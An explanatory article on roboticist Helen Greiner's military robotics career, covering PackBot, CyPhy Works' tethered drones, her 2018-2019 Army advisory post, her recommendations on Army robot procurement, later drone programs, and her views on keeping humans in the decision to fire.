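# Helen Greiner on military robots: her US Army advisory role and her views on how armed forces adopt them

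## Greiner's career in military robotics and her post at the US Army

Helen Greiner (born 1967) is an American roboticist and entrepreneur. In 1990 she founded iRobot with Colin Angle and Rodney Brooks. The company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and developed PackBot, a small tracked robot that US forces used in Afghanistan and Iraq for scouting and bomb disposal. She later founded CyPhy Works, which built tethered drones. In June 2018 she joined the US Army's acquisition office as an expert on robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. While there, she spoke at industry conferences about how the Army buys robots and what it could do better.

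Greiner is one of the few people who have sold robots to an army and then advised the same army on buying them. She knew what a supplier needs to survive between contracts, and she had watched one product go from prototype to thousands of units. This experience is the main reason to take her views on military buying seriously, but it is also a reason for some caution, because a robot company would welcome much of what she later recommended.

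### PackBot

Greiner studied mechanical engineering and computer science at MIT. She was iRobot's president until 2004 and its chairman until October 2008. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the Pentagon, sponsored a group that built a robot called Urbie. PackBot was Urbie's field-ready successor, according to NASA. In a 2018 LinkedIn post quoted in Xconomy's *After Departing CyPhy, Helen Greiner to Help U.S. Army in Robotics*, Greiner recalled that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, she went around the office muttering that "our robots could really help soldiers if we could just get deployed".

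In 2002, soldiers in Afghanistan were searching caves that might hold booby traps. CBS News reported in *Readying Robots For War* that they usually tied a rope around an infantryman's waist and had him crawl in, tossing a grappling hook ahead to probe for mines. According to the Rapid Equipping Force's *REF History*, the Army's vice chief of staff asked whether robots could help and whether anyone could demonstrate one in the war zone within 90 days. A special team bought PackBots in less than 30 days. CBS News reported that they were first used six weeks after the Pentagon's request, at a cave complex near the Pakistani border. Each of these first robots cost $45,000 and weighed 42 pounds. A soldier steered it by remote control and watched the video it sent back.

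One of the robots, nicknamed Fester, drove into a wooden beam in front of a crowd of giggling villagers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Afghanistan, a new robosoldier goes to war*. Colonel Bruce Jette, who led the robotics team, told the newspaper that conventional forces had never before used robots in wartime.

Greiner told Durant (2003) that the soldiers at first saw no need for robots, since they had trained to clear caves themselves, but "started calling for the robots" once they stood at a dark cave mouth with an enemy possibly inside. They then complained that the radio signal did not get through the walls of deep caves, so Tom Frost, an iRobot engineer, improvised a chain of repeaters from old Soviet trucks. Soldiers also sketched an extendable neck, which iRobot was already developing and then made its top priority. Greiner's later advice to the Army, to get early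 versions to users and improve them from there, closely matches this episode.

*Fielding* is the military term for giving units equipment to use. PackBot was fielded through an emergency purchase, which is an unreliable basis for a business. A steadier source of sales is a *program of record*, an acquisition program with its own approved place in the military budget. Joseph Dyer, the retired vice admiral who ran iRobot's government division, argued in *Robots on the battlefield* that inventive robot companies would not survive the coming shakeout unless they could show they could produce for a major program of record. iRobot had been an engineering company, and it had to add contract managers, logistics and supplier management before it could sell to the military on those terms.

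How many PackBots followed depends on the year and on what one counts. In 2005 the Associated Press reported 150 deployed at that time. In June 2006 Greiner, then iRobot's chairman, told a panel in Washington that the company had sold over 500 to the military, as Rash (2006) reported in *Robots Clean Floors—and Save Lives, Panel Says*. Dyer's paper, which has no date but seems to come from about 2007, marks the delivery of the thousandth. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2010) put sales at more than 3,500 by that November. A book chapter from 2012 gave 4,000 deployed, and a 2019 speaker biography, NDIA's *Helen Greiner*, gave 6,000. (NDIA is the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body.)

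These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the 150 were robots in the field at one moment, the later figures are running totals, and some figures count sales while others count deployments. It is harder to tell how much of the total to credit to Greiner. NDIA attributed the 6,000 to the culture she built at iRobot, but she had stepped down as chair in 2008, and if StrategyPage's figure is right, about 2,500 of those robots came after 2010. Estimates of lives saved are even less certain. In 2006 Greiner spoke of dozens of troops. In her 2018 post she wrote that the military credited iRobot's machines with saving hundreds of soldiers and thousands of civilians, but the passage Xconomy quoted doesn't explain how they were counted.

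### CyPhy Works and the advisory seats

Greiner founded CyPhy Works in Massachusetts in 2008 and ran it until September 2016. She then became its chief technology officer, and Lance Vanden Brook, who had worked at Kiva Systems and Amazon, replaced her as chief executive. Primack (2016) first reported the change in *Helen Greiner Is No Longer CEO of CyPhyWorks*.

The company ran a thin cable from the ground to the drone to carry power and data. Flight time therefore no longer depended on a battery, and the operator did not need a radio link that an enemy could jam. CyPhy Works first built a pocket-sized version for flying into buildings, caves and tunnels, and delivered a few to the Air Force. Customers liked the tether and asked for a larger drone that could stay in the air. The result, PARC, was a 15-pound, six-rotor aircraft about three feet across that could hover at around 400 feet for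 more than 200 hours. These details come from *Persistence on a Leash*, a Department of Defense article on what the Pentagon's small-business research grants had achieved.

The company received public money from the beginning. The National Science Foundation made the first small-business award in 2009, DARPA funded the next phase in 2010, and the Air Force added another award. Greiner called the small-business funding vital. Private investors also backed the company, which had raised at least $34.75 million by 2018, according to Xconomy. The Army and the Air Force were both customers. The Army and the Marine Corps deployed PARC, partly through the Rapid Equipping Force, a quick-purchase unit the Army had set up after the cave robots' success. The Defense Department article claiming that PARC saved lives is a success story written to promote a grant program, and its source for the claim is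 Greiner's account of what a Special Forces representative had told her.

Greiner also advised the Army during these years. A biography from the 2016 Global Entrepreneurship Summit, *Greiner, Helen*, lists her as a past member of the Army Science Board, the Army's panel of outside scientific advisers, and of a visiting committee at the Army War College. She had also been a trustee of NDIA and the elected president of the Robotics Technology Consortium, an industry group. The biography gives no dates for these positions, but Greiner had helped run robot companies almost continuously since 1990, so her advisory work before 2016 must have overlapped with her business.

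### The appointment

Greiner took the oath on June 4, 2018, and explained the move in her LinkedIn post "Why I Accepted an Offer From Army". Her formal title was highly qualified expert (HQE) for robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence; "special advisor" is a description of the role.

An HQE is a temporary Defense Department appointee with special knowledge gained mainly in business or academia. Under section 9903 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may appoint HQEs from outside the civil service and the military without following the normal federal hiring rules. They may serve for five years, plus one more if the Secretary finds that national security missions require it, and the department may employ no more than 2,500 at a time. Their basic pay is capped at the maximum for senior-level federal jobs.

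The law does not specify how much authority an HQE has. When the Department of Defense set up the scheme in about 2004, its guidance, *Employment of Highly Qualified Experts*, barred the services from using these appointments for continuing functions, "including work of a policy, decision-making, or managerial nature". By the time Greiner joined, that guidance had been replaced by an instruction issued in April 2013 and amended in January 2017, which is still listed in *DoW Issuances*, the index of what is now the Department of War. The 2004 wording therefore shows what the scheme was meant for but may not match the exact limits on her job. In 2019, NDIA printed the letters SES, for Senior Executive Service, after her name. HQEs have a separate kind of appointment with its own pay plan, so the letters probably indicated comparable seniority.

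She worked under the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology (ASA(ALT)), a Senate-confirmed civilian who oversees what the Army develops and buys, from research and testing through fielding to disposal. In 2018 that was Bruce Jette, who as a colonel had gone into the field with the first PackBots. He had taken office on January 2, five months before Greiner arrived. His Pentagon biography, STIB's *Bruce Jette*, puts the procurement budget he managed at nearly $90 billion a year and the acquisition workforce at more than 35,000 people. He may have recruited Greiner, but neither his biography nor Xconomy's report of her appointment mentions a connection between them.

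Her daily work is harder to reconstruct. One of her primary jobs was to identify promising enabling technologies for future unmanned vehicles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army robotics expert urges industry to get involved with unmanned enabling technologies* (2019). Unmanned vehicles have no one aboard and are either steered remotely or act on their own. Enabling technologies, such as sensors, controllers and data links, can be used in many different vehicles. She also talked to suppliers, which was the more visible part of her job. In April 2019, she gave a keynote at NDIA's robotics conference at Fort Benning, Georgia, which NDIA billed as helping industry understand the Army's effort to transform acquisitions. That August, she addressed a conference of the main trade association for unmanned systems in Washington. This evidence is consistent with a role scouting for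 technology and explaining the Army to companies, but it does not show her choosing a supplier or approving a purchase.

The August 2019 talk is also the last dated record of her in the post. In September 2020 she became chief executive of Tertill, whose solar-powered robot weeds gardens. The exact date she left the Army is unclear. me.sh's *Helen Greiner*, an automatically compiled profile, gives her Army years as 2018 to 2020, which is plausible but weak evidence. If she left before taking the Tertill job, she served at most a little over two years of a possible six.

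### Advising a former customer

The appointment put someone who had sold robots to the Army into the office that spends the Army's procurement money. If a ban on decision-making work still applied in 2018, it would have reduced the risk of favoritism but not removed it, because an adviser who identifies promising technologies can influence spending without signing contracts.

Greiner had stepped down as iRobot's chair almost ten years earlier, and the company had since sold its defense business, which operated as Endeavor Robotics. Her connection to CyPhy Works was more recent. Xconomy wrote that she left in late 2017 and gave up her board seat, citing what a company spokesperson had reportedly told the Boston news site BostInno. Xconomy was still trying to confirm this with the company when it published.

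Under a federal ethics rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 CFR § 2635.502* (2021), a government employee has a "covered relationship" with any organization she served as an officer or director "within the last year". She should stay out of a specific matter involving that organization if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorizes her to take part. For someone who left CyPhy Works in late 2017, the year would have ended in late 2018, roughly six months into the Army job, or later if she kept her board seat after leaving her job at the company. According to The Immigrant Learning Center, the company became Aria Insights in 2019, turned to analytics software and then shut down.

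A founder who resigns from a company's board can still own its stock. Xconomy did not report whether Greiner kept shares in either company, or whether she had agreed to stay out of particular decisions.

Some exposure of this sort comes with the scheme, because Congress wrote the HQE law to bring in people from outside government, and someone who knows how to get a robot from a laboratory to a platoon has very likely worked in the business of selling them. Still, the overlap could be close. In *Military Robot Development*, her slides for the April 2019 keynote, Greiner listed small unmanned ground vehicles among the "great opportunities" in the field. iRobot had won an Army contract for that class of robot years before, and Endeavor Robotics was an obvious candidate to build more. In August she urged companies to join industry consortia, and she had once been president of one. In both cases,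 though, she was pointing a whole industry toward a market and did not single out a company she had worked for.

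## How Greiner thinks the Army should buy robots

Greiner's fullest statement on military buying is the slide deck for her April 2019 keynote, which she gave ten months into the Army job. One slide, "Think in Generations", lays out a cycle: innovate, develop and test a robot, roll it out to selected units, then test, upgrade, purchase and repeat. Another lists "Things We Could Improve". The bullets are terse and mostly give no reasons, so readers have to infer them from how armies buy things and from what had happened to her own products.

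### The buying cycle

Traditionally, in a large military purchase, officials write a detailed requirement, companies spend years developing a machine to meet it, and the Army then buys the finished design in bulk. This suits equipment that changes slowly, but a robot's cameras, radios and computers may be out of date by the time the first unit receives it.

Greiner's cycle also starts with development and testing, but the Army then gives a small batch to selected units before the design is final. Soldiers find faults that engineers on a test range miss, and a fault is much cheaper to fix in 30 robots than in 3,000. The company upgrades the design, and the Army buys more of the improved version, which becomes the starting point for the next generation. PackBot had developed in roughly this way after Afghanistan. Greiner answered the objection that the technology isn't ready by saying that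 "the only way to make it ready is to build". She wrote that multi-generation product lines "are more likely to succeed than one shot development efforts".

Small early purchases also help with the *valley of death*, the gap between a working prototype and a funded purchase, where the military abandons many technologies. Research money pays for the prototype, but the purchase needs procurement money, which officials plan years ahead. A start-up with one product often can't wait for the next budget the way a large contractor can.

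Greiner had raised this problem before she worked for the Army. As chief executive of CyPhy Works, she said in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, that there was a "gap" between developing near-term technology and getting it into the system. She also said that the military could buy disruptive technology faster. Ann Roosevelt reported the remarks in an undated Defense Daily article that called CyPhy Works a new company, so Greiner probably made them in the first years after its founding in 2008.

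She also asked the Army to "commit to quantity predictions" and "keep production lines running", which matter mainly to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that expects to sell 2,000 robots can pay for tooling and order parts in bulk, which lowers the price per robot. If orders stop for a year, trained workers leave, parts suppliers find other customers, and the Army pays to restart production.

The "Generations" slide has the line "If you are not fielding, you are failing" at the bottom, which Greiner attributed to General Rick Lynch. Lynch had commanded a division in Iraq in which 153 soldiers died, and he believed robots could have kept many of them out of danger. Magnuson, in *If you're not fielding, you're failing*, described him confronting a Pentagon official, Melissa Flagg, at an earlier NDIA conference over a slide that put robotic capabilities off until the mid-2020s. Lynch was criticizing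 the Pentagon for repeated delays, but when Greiner used the line in August 2019, she was telling companies to find some kind of funding and get moving, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

### Best value and the xBot contract

Greiner asked for suppliers to be chosen on *best value* (quality, record and price together) rather than lowest cost. Under that request she listed past delivery of a similar product, multi-generation design and user feedback, which she seems to have wanted buyers to weigh alongside price.

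A robot with a lower price can cost more overall if it works less of the time. As an invented example, suppose one robot costs $80,000 and works 60 percent of the time, while another costs $100,000 and works 90 percent of the time. A unit that needs 90 working robots on an average day would have to buy 150 of the cheaper model, for $12 million, or 100 of the better one, for $10 million. The cheaper robot would have to work 72 percent of the time for the totals to be equal.

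The buyer has to know those percentages before signing, which is difficult because brochures are a poor guide. Past deliveries and reports from soldiers are better, which may be why Greiner put them under the same bullet.

iRobot had lost a contract under a lowest-price rule while Greiner was its chairman. In July 2007 the Army opened an urgent competition, known as xBot, for robots to detect and identify improvised bombs. The winner was a small Illinois company, and its press release described the terms as a "technically acceptable, low price basis". Under such a rule a bid either passes the technical test or fails it, and the cheapest bid that passes wins. Robotic FX (2007) announced a $279.9 million contract for its Negotiator robot, with 101 robots in the first order and 3,000 expected over five years. iRobot had bid $286 million. Both companies had met the technical requirements, according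 to Buderi, in *IRobot Wins $286 Million Army Contract*.

The bids were therefore about 2 percent apart, or roughly $2,000 per robot, including spares and training. Under a best-value rule, a small difference in reliability could have outweighed the difference in price. If the Negotiator worked 90 percent of the time, PackBot would have needed to work only 92 percent of the time to make up for its higher price.

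Joseph Dyer of iRobot thought the difference was far larger, and compared the two machines to a Volkswagen and a Humvee, according to Xconomy's *In Coda to Robotic FX Lawsuit, iRobot Introduces Its Own Version* (2008). His company sold the robot he likened to the Humvee. The same article cites an investigation by Noah Schachtman of Wired, who suggested that Army officials had "tuned" the requirements toward the Negotiator because they found it more affordable and easier to use. If Schachtman was right, some of the buyers preferred the simpler robot for reasons beyond its bid price, and a best-value contest might have had the same result. There was evidently some market for a small, basic robot, since iRobot brought out its own version of the Negotiator in 2008.

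iRobot got the contract in the end, but not because the Army reconsidered quality. It had sued Robotic FX in August 2007, alleging that the Negotiator was a knock-off of PackBot. Robotic FX's president, Jameel Ahed, was a former iRobot employee, and it emerged during the lawsuits that he had destroyed evidence. In October the contracting officer, Joanne Byrd, wrote that iRobot's protests were "not clearly meritorious" but raised questions about the award. Xconomy's *Army Is Prepared to Award “XBot” Contract to IRobot* explains what she did next: she set the award aside and reassessed whether Robotic FX was a "responsible" contractor, a test of competence and integrity. If it failed, the work would go to "the next lowest bidder, iRobot". By December it had, at $286 million.

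So the lowest-price rule stayed in place throughout. Greiner knew the dispute first-hand, because she briefed investors on the litigation in an earnings call that autumn (iRobot, 2007). Her 2019 slides don't mention xBot, but under the criteria she recommended, iRobot would have started with an advantage because it had already delivered PackBots to the war zones.

The aftermath also bears on her point about production lines. Xconomy's *Calling New Contract a “Sustaining Bridge” to IRobot’s Future Plans* reports that Dyer called the contract a "sustaining bridge" and expected to deliver the first robots on January 8. That was three weeks after the company announced the award, and a manufacturer with an idle factory could hardly have promised delivery so soon.

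### Futures Command and the new contracts

Greiner also listed improvements made by 2019, including Army Futures Command, which the Army had created in 2018 to plan its future equipment. She approved of its "new way of doing business" and its closer working relationships. Its cross-functional teams brought the people who write requirements together with engineers, testers and buyers, and worked closely with the program offices under ASA(ALT), where Greiner worked.

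Another improvement was *middle-tier acquisition*, which Congress created in section 804 of the 2016 defense authorization act. It lets a program skip much of the usual requirements process if it can demonstrate a prototype in the field, or finish fielding a proven product, within five years. She also credited consortium contracts, in which the Army makes an agreement with a group of companies and universities, then invites the members to bid on particular problems. These agreements, called other transaction agreements, fall outside most federal procurement regulations, so a small company without a compliance department has a better chance.

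In August 2019 Greiner urged companies to join such consortia, saying that "there is money flowing into these consortia for competitive bid". She also suggested:

- small-business research grants, which had helped to start CyPhy Works
- broad agency announcements, which are open calls for research proposals
- innovation days at the Army's Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office
- rapid innovation funds
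- cooperative research agreements with government laboratories
- DARPA projects
- unsolicited white papers.

Greiner pointed out that becoming a program of record is not the only way for a company to work with the Army. But most of the other routes pay for research and prototypes, so a company could use several of them and still end up in the valley of death between prototype and production.

The Army deactivated Futures Command on October 2, 2025, after seven years, and combined it with the command responsible for training and doctrine (Breaking Defense, 2025). At the ceremony, its last commander, General James Rainey, called the creation of Futures Command "one of the boldest and best decisions" the Army had made, and said the merger was a good one too (Military Times, *Inside the US Army's new modernization mega command*, 2025). A smaller Futures and Concepts Command, activated in February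 2026 under the merged organization, continues some of the old command's work (U.S. Army, 2026). The reorganization is weak evidence of whether Greiner's praise was justified, and the programs on her slides are a better test.

### Three programs from her slides

Greiner named the Robotic Combat Vehicle as one opportunity to use robots on riskier missions. The Army developed it using both of the contract types she had credited. In January 2020, the Army announced an other transaction agreement for prototypes from QinetiQ and Textron, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. The report's 2025 edition describes a middle-tier prototyping effort with four competing teams.

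By March 2025 the Army had chosen Textron's Ripsaw M3 for its Robotic Combat Vehicle program, according to three anonymous sources in Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025). Two months later the Army canceled development, which IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* attributes to complexity and rising costs. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, called the decision "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. By August the Army was looking for commercial robotic vehicles at no more than $650,000 each.

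Canceling a vehicle after the prototype stage is much cheaper than canceling it after production starts, so this wasn't necessarily a bad decision. But the program failed by Lynch's standard. The flexible contracts produced prototypes, yet the Army didn't want the finished vehicle at its price.

The Soldier Borne Sensor, a palm-sized reconnaissance drone that a soldier carries, went much better. The Army's first order, in 2018, was worth $2.6 million. Repeat orders took the total past $85 million (Host, *US Army awards FLIR Systems contract for Black Hornet 3 palm-sized UAVs*), and it had passed $215 million by the time the Army moved to the next model (Shephard Media, *Teledyne FLIR Defense Wins $91 million deal for Black Hornet 4 UAS*). Teledyne FLIR Defense (2024) put the new contract at up to $91 million over five years, with $25 million in initial orders. This sequence of a small first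 purchase, repeat orders and an upgraded model closely matches Greiner's cycle. The program was already under way when she gave the keynote, so she may have been describing something she could see working.

Short Range Reconnaissance, which supplies small drones to platoons, has also gone through several generations, but with more changes of supplier. Skydio provided the first tranche. In November 2024 the Army chose a quadcopter from Teal Drones, a subsidiary of Red Cat, for the second, but had not yet decided how many to buy, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Red Cat’s small quadcopter for 2nd Short-Range Reconnaissance tranche* (2024). Skydio then returned as a second-tranche supplier, and the Army ordered its X10D in December 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025). In June 2026 the Army held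 another fly-off and picked five companies, including Skydio and Teal, for checks on whether they were ready to manufacture, according to Winkler (2026), in *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off*.

The Army officer in charge of these small drones, Lieutenant Colonel Mike Carroll, told Winkler that soldiers' "invaluable feedback" helped ensure that the equipment was right. For *Closing the Loop*, Olsen, Hillion and Smith (2026) interviewed people ranging from junior drone operators to Pentagon program managers. Operators in the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Italy, however, said that the X10D lost its connection at under two kilometers and that its controller took ten minutes to start. Some supply shipments came with incompatible batteries. The operators also said that no one had ever asked for their opinion of these systems.

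This was a student project on one brigade, and Nils Olsen, who once commanded a company there, now runs a start-up that makes mission-planning software for front-line units. But it points to a weakness in Greiner's cycle, which is that the Army can buy generation after generation of robots and still learn little unless someone is responsible for taking soldiers' complaints back to the engineers. Olsen and colleagues also estimated that approvals take up 60 percent of the time between a decision to buy and operational deployment. Better contracts alone would not shorten the approvals.

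### Drone Dominance

The largest recent attempt to buy in successive generations is the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, a $1.1 billion, four-stage competition for cheap attack drones that destroy themselves on impact. It began in 2025, years after Greiner's time at the Army, so any resemblance to her advice doesn't show that she influenced it. The Boston Globe's *Smart, cheap, deadly* (2026) gives the goal as more than 300,000 drones in two years. The official target is now lower, at over 200,000 by 2027, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026).

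Each stage, called a Gauntlet, resembles one round of Greiner's cycle. Military operators fly the competing drones, the Pentagon orders from the best performers, and about six months later the contest opens again with harder tests. The Pentagon announces in advance how many drones it plans to buy, rising from 30,000 to 150,000 per stage, and wants the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000.

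The drones improved between rounds. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent reached 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The models and test conditions also changed, so the comparison is loose, but such a jump is hard to explain without real progress. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second group of winners.

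Deliveries have been slower than planned. The first winners were supposed to finish within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the program's order tracker, and only three of the 11 companies had finished, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. (Officials usually give the first order as 30,000.) Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from suppliers that US law allows, since the cheapest ones are Chinese. The organizers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make more parts. Forecasts of order quantities can do that, but building new factories takes longer than a six-month stage of the program.

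### Incumbents and outdated machines

Giving credit for past delivery puts new companies at a disadvantage, because they have delivered nothing. In 2019 the rule would have helped established robot makers such as iRobot's former defense business. Olsen and colleagues made a related complaint about small drones, arguing that the Army favors companies that can produce in volume over companies that "have built something that works".

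Greiner's slides partly answer this. She asked for delivery of a "similar product", so a company might qualify through sales to other customers. Robotic FX, for example, had sold robots to police forces. She also wanted "healthy competition of ideas" and common parts that would help small companies compete. The cycle itself is probably a more useful answer, because a small order for selected units gives a newcomer the chance to build a record.

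Drone Dominance shows how the military can reward companies for past delivery while still making them compete often for new orders. Larger, older aerospace companies were mostly absent from the first Gauntlet, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* (2026). Neros, a specialist in small attack drones, delivered all 2,400 of the drones it owed and received a bonus order for 2,000 more. It still had to compete in the second round, where it came first in one category and third in the other. Skycutter, the top scorer in the first round, fell to fourth in one category and off the leaderboard in the other. The Soldier Borne Sensor program, by contrast, has stayed with the Black Hornet through both phases.

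Committing to quantities also risks obliging the Army to keep buying a machine after something better appears. Greiner's cycle puts an upgrade before each purchase, and she wrote that leaders should change their minds "when presented with new data". Her phrase "commit to quantity predictions" leaves open how firm the commitment should be. The xBot contract allowed for up to 3,000 robots but did not oblige the Army to buy them. Almost three years in, iRobot (2010) reported orders worth about $143 million, half of the ceiling. The latest order paid for software and parts to upgrade older robots to a newer version. The Army remained free to change course, but a manufacturer that had built a factory for the full amount would have been in trouble.

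One compromise is to promise money for a type of machine without specifying the model. The Army did something like this in 2008 with a contract of up to $200 million for PackBots and other iRobot products, according to Xconomy's *IRobot Wins Open-Ended, $200M Army Contract*. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Robert Collins, the senior officer in the acquisition office where Greiner had worked, said the Army was considering a broader version, which would merge separate budget lines into groups such as drones or electronic warfare. He explained in GovConWire's *Army Exploring Rapid Acquisition Authorities to Move Faster With AI* (2026) that threats and technologies are hard to predict. Merging budget lines would make it easier for the Army to drop an outdated drone, but would give its manufacturer less of the certainty Greiner was asking for.

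## What Greiner wants military robots to do and who should decide to fire

In the April 2019 slides that set out her buying cycle, Greiner also wrote that "there better be darn good reasons" for using a robot in battle, because of its drawbacks. She warned that extra complexity might make a robot less reliable and would make it harder to service. Its sensors may transmit energy that an enemy can detect. It is also less autonomous than a soldier and has no "common sense".

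Her reasons mostly follow from having nobody aboard. Designers don't have to protect a crew or make it comfortable, missions can last longer, and soldiers can stay farther from danger. She had made the same case in June 2006, when she was iRobot's chairman, saying "You're making a decision to put a robot at risk," according to United Press International's *Robotic technology lowers military risks* (2006). There is some evidence that putting robots at risk protects people. A Defense Department employee who received the Navy's blown-up bomb-disposal robots counted more than 260 damaged by blasts between 1997 and 2012, according to Defense One's *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (2018). He estimated that each one meant at least one fewer human casualty, but this is a guess, since nobody knows how many of those bombs would have killed or injured someone.

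Greiner's more unusual claim was that a robot could be more careful than a soldier about shooting. Under "riskier missions" she wrote that it could get closer, check for non-combatants, "shoot second" and wait for "commander sign off". The bullet points have no explanation, but the reasoning is fairly clear. A soldier who meets an armed stranger in a doorway may die if he hesitates. If only a robot is at risk, its operator can look for longer, ask a superior, and even let the other person fire first.

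This works best when the robot is alone. If it is escorting soldiers, waiting to be shot at puts them in danger too. The operator also has to see what the robot sees, because telling a fighter from a frightened resident takes the common sense Greiner said robots lack.

### Sensors and controls

In her August 2019 talk, Greiner urged designers to emphasize passive sensors because active ones can reveal a robot's position, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Active sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), send out energy and detect what bounces back. An enemy with a suitable receiver can pick up that energy and find the robot. Passive sensors, such as cameras, thermal imagers and microphones, only receive energy.

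She had seen the value of stealth in the 1990s, when iRobot took a prototype called ROAMS to a military exercise in Colorado. The robot had to approach parked planes without a soldier in the hills noticing. Defense One reported that it ran cool enough to stay invisible on thermal imaging.

Passive sensing is harder than using lidar because software has to work out distances from camera images instead of measuring them directly. Greiner predicted in her slides that passive techniques would "mature". She also suggested that off-road combat vehicles could benefit from work on self-driving cars, but many of those cars use lidar, and their makers have little reason to care whether someone can detect it. A robot with only passive sensors can still be detected by its radio signal if it sends live video to its operator.

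She also wanted *drive-by-wire*, in which electrical signals replace the mechanical links between a driver's controls and the steering, gears, brakes and throttle. A computer can then send those signals instead of a driver. Without it, engineers converting a truck into a robot have to add motors that turn the wheel and push the pedals. In her slides, she extended the idea to turrets and automatic loading, and listed loading ammunition as a good job for robots because it is "labor intensive and unchanging".

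### Common parts

In the same August talk, Greiner listed common controllers and modular payloads among the things the Army wants. A payload is an attachment, such as a camera or a mechanical arm. Suppose the Army has six robots and eight payloads. If each combination needs its own connection, engineers have to design and test 48 connections. With a shared standard, they have to make 14 products conform to it.

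Greiner expected common parts to reduce maintenance costs, help with certification by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and let programs reuse each other's technology. She also thought common parts would help small companies compete, presumably because a firm with a good gripper could sell it without building a whole robot.

Her candidate standards included the Ubuntu Linux operating system, Ethernet or USB-C connections, the Robot Operating System (ROS), and the Army's Interoperability Profiles, which specify how robots, controllers and payloads connect. Despite its name, ROS is a set of free software tools that lets the separate programs on a robot exchange data. For example, a camera program can use it to pass images to a navigation program. ROS-M is a military version.

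Greiner wanted every project to use the newer ROS 2. She quoted the chief executive of Open Robotics, the organization behind ROS, who said the first version was invaluable for research but couldn't reasonably go through quality assurance for safety-critical products. His organization was designing ROS 2 so that it could. Greiner also asked for better support for embedded systems, the small computers built into a machine's components.

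She said common parts "MUST NOT" stifle innovation or reduce performance, for example by adding too much latency (delay). A vehicle moving at 10 meters per second travels an extra meter for every tenth of a second of delay in its controls. She allowed exceptions for good reasons and added that they "may dictate future direction", so a design that broke the rules and worked better could become the next standard. She also said the Army had to respect companies' intellectual property, their "secret sauce". A standard can do this by specifying only how parts connect and leaving their internal designs private.

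If robots share software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to use that flaw against many kinds of robot. Greiner warned in August that on-board computers would be targets for cyberattack, but she doesn't discuss this risk in her slides on common parts.

The problem she described hasn't gone away. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, every drone manufacturer still supplies control software that works only with its own drones. In May 2026 the Army brought companies to Fort Carson, Colorado, for a sprint to connect their systems through open interfaces. Ukraine, by contrast, uses around 400 types of drone with one battlefield software system, Delta, which suggests Greiner was right that an army could share software across varied machines. But Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as front-line units asked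 for more. CSIS criticizes the US military for starting with grand concepts and pushing them down to users, and a list of standards from the Pentagon could go wrong in the same way.

### Jamming and the decision to fire

Greiner's views on lethal decisions are known mainly from two reporters' paraphrases. In 2005, when she was iRobot's chairman, the Associated Press reported that she had said robots should not have the power to decide on their own whether to take a human life. None of iRobot's military robots was armed or autonomous at the time. In April 2018, about two months before she joined the Army, Defense One reported that she considered a weaponized robot acceptable as long as a human pulled the trigger, even remotely. According to the article, she and others saw a moral difference between a robot deciding to kill someone and a robot that a person orders to do it.

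She did not object to armed robots as such. In 2007, when she was chairman of iRobot, the company released a semi-autonomous robot with a gun that could fire 16 rounds a second, although nobody used it in the field. She told Defense One that she wouldn't want a son or daughter of hers to have to "stick their head around the corner and take a shot".

In her 2019 slides, Greiner listed commander sign-off as a benefit of robots. She also predicted that enemies would disrupt communications and that robots would become more autonomous as a result. She repeated the second point in August, when she called for new kinds of autonomy to overcome attacks on sensors and data links. Both points bear on autonomous weapons, but the slides don't mention these weapons by name, and no later statement by Greiner on the subject has come to light.

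The two ideas are compatible if the robot's autonomy is in moving and observing. A robot that has lost its link can steer around a ditch, keep watch or drive home. Greiner also wanted robots to point out "potential items of interest" and turrets to track targets automatically. A person can still decide whether to fire after a machine has done both.

The difficulty comes when an armed robot facing a possible target loses its link to its commander, so it can't send a picture or receive an answer. Its designers could make it hold fire, which is consistent with everything Greiner is on record as saying. They could let it attack only a target that a person had approved before the link failed. This probably passes her test too, since a person gave the order, but a civilian may have walked into the line of fire since then. Or they could let the robot choose a target itself, which the Associated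 Press reported that she opposed.

Greiner doesn't choose between these options in her slides. Holding fire is the safest for bystanders, but it lets an enemy stop the robot from shooting by jamming it, so an army facing heavy jamming will be tempted to let the robot do more on its own. "Shoot second" doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that automatically returns fire is choosing a target and may choose the wrong person. Her case is weakest here, because checking for non-combatants and getting a commander's approval both depend on the communications that she expected to fail.

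Greiner answered the objection that robots lack common sense by saying that missiles have none either: "use appropriately". The comparison fits only some robots. A soldier who fires a missile at a tank has already decided that it is a tank and that destroying it is justified, and the situation usually has only seconds or minutes to change before the missile hits. A robot with a short task and a target chosen by a person is in much the same position, but one that patrols a street for hours will meet people who weren't there when someone gave the order.

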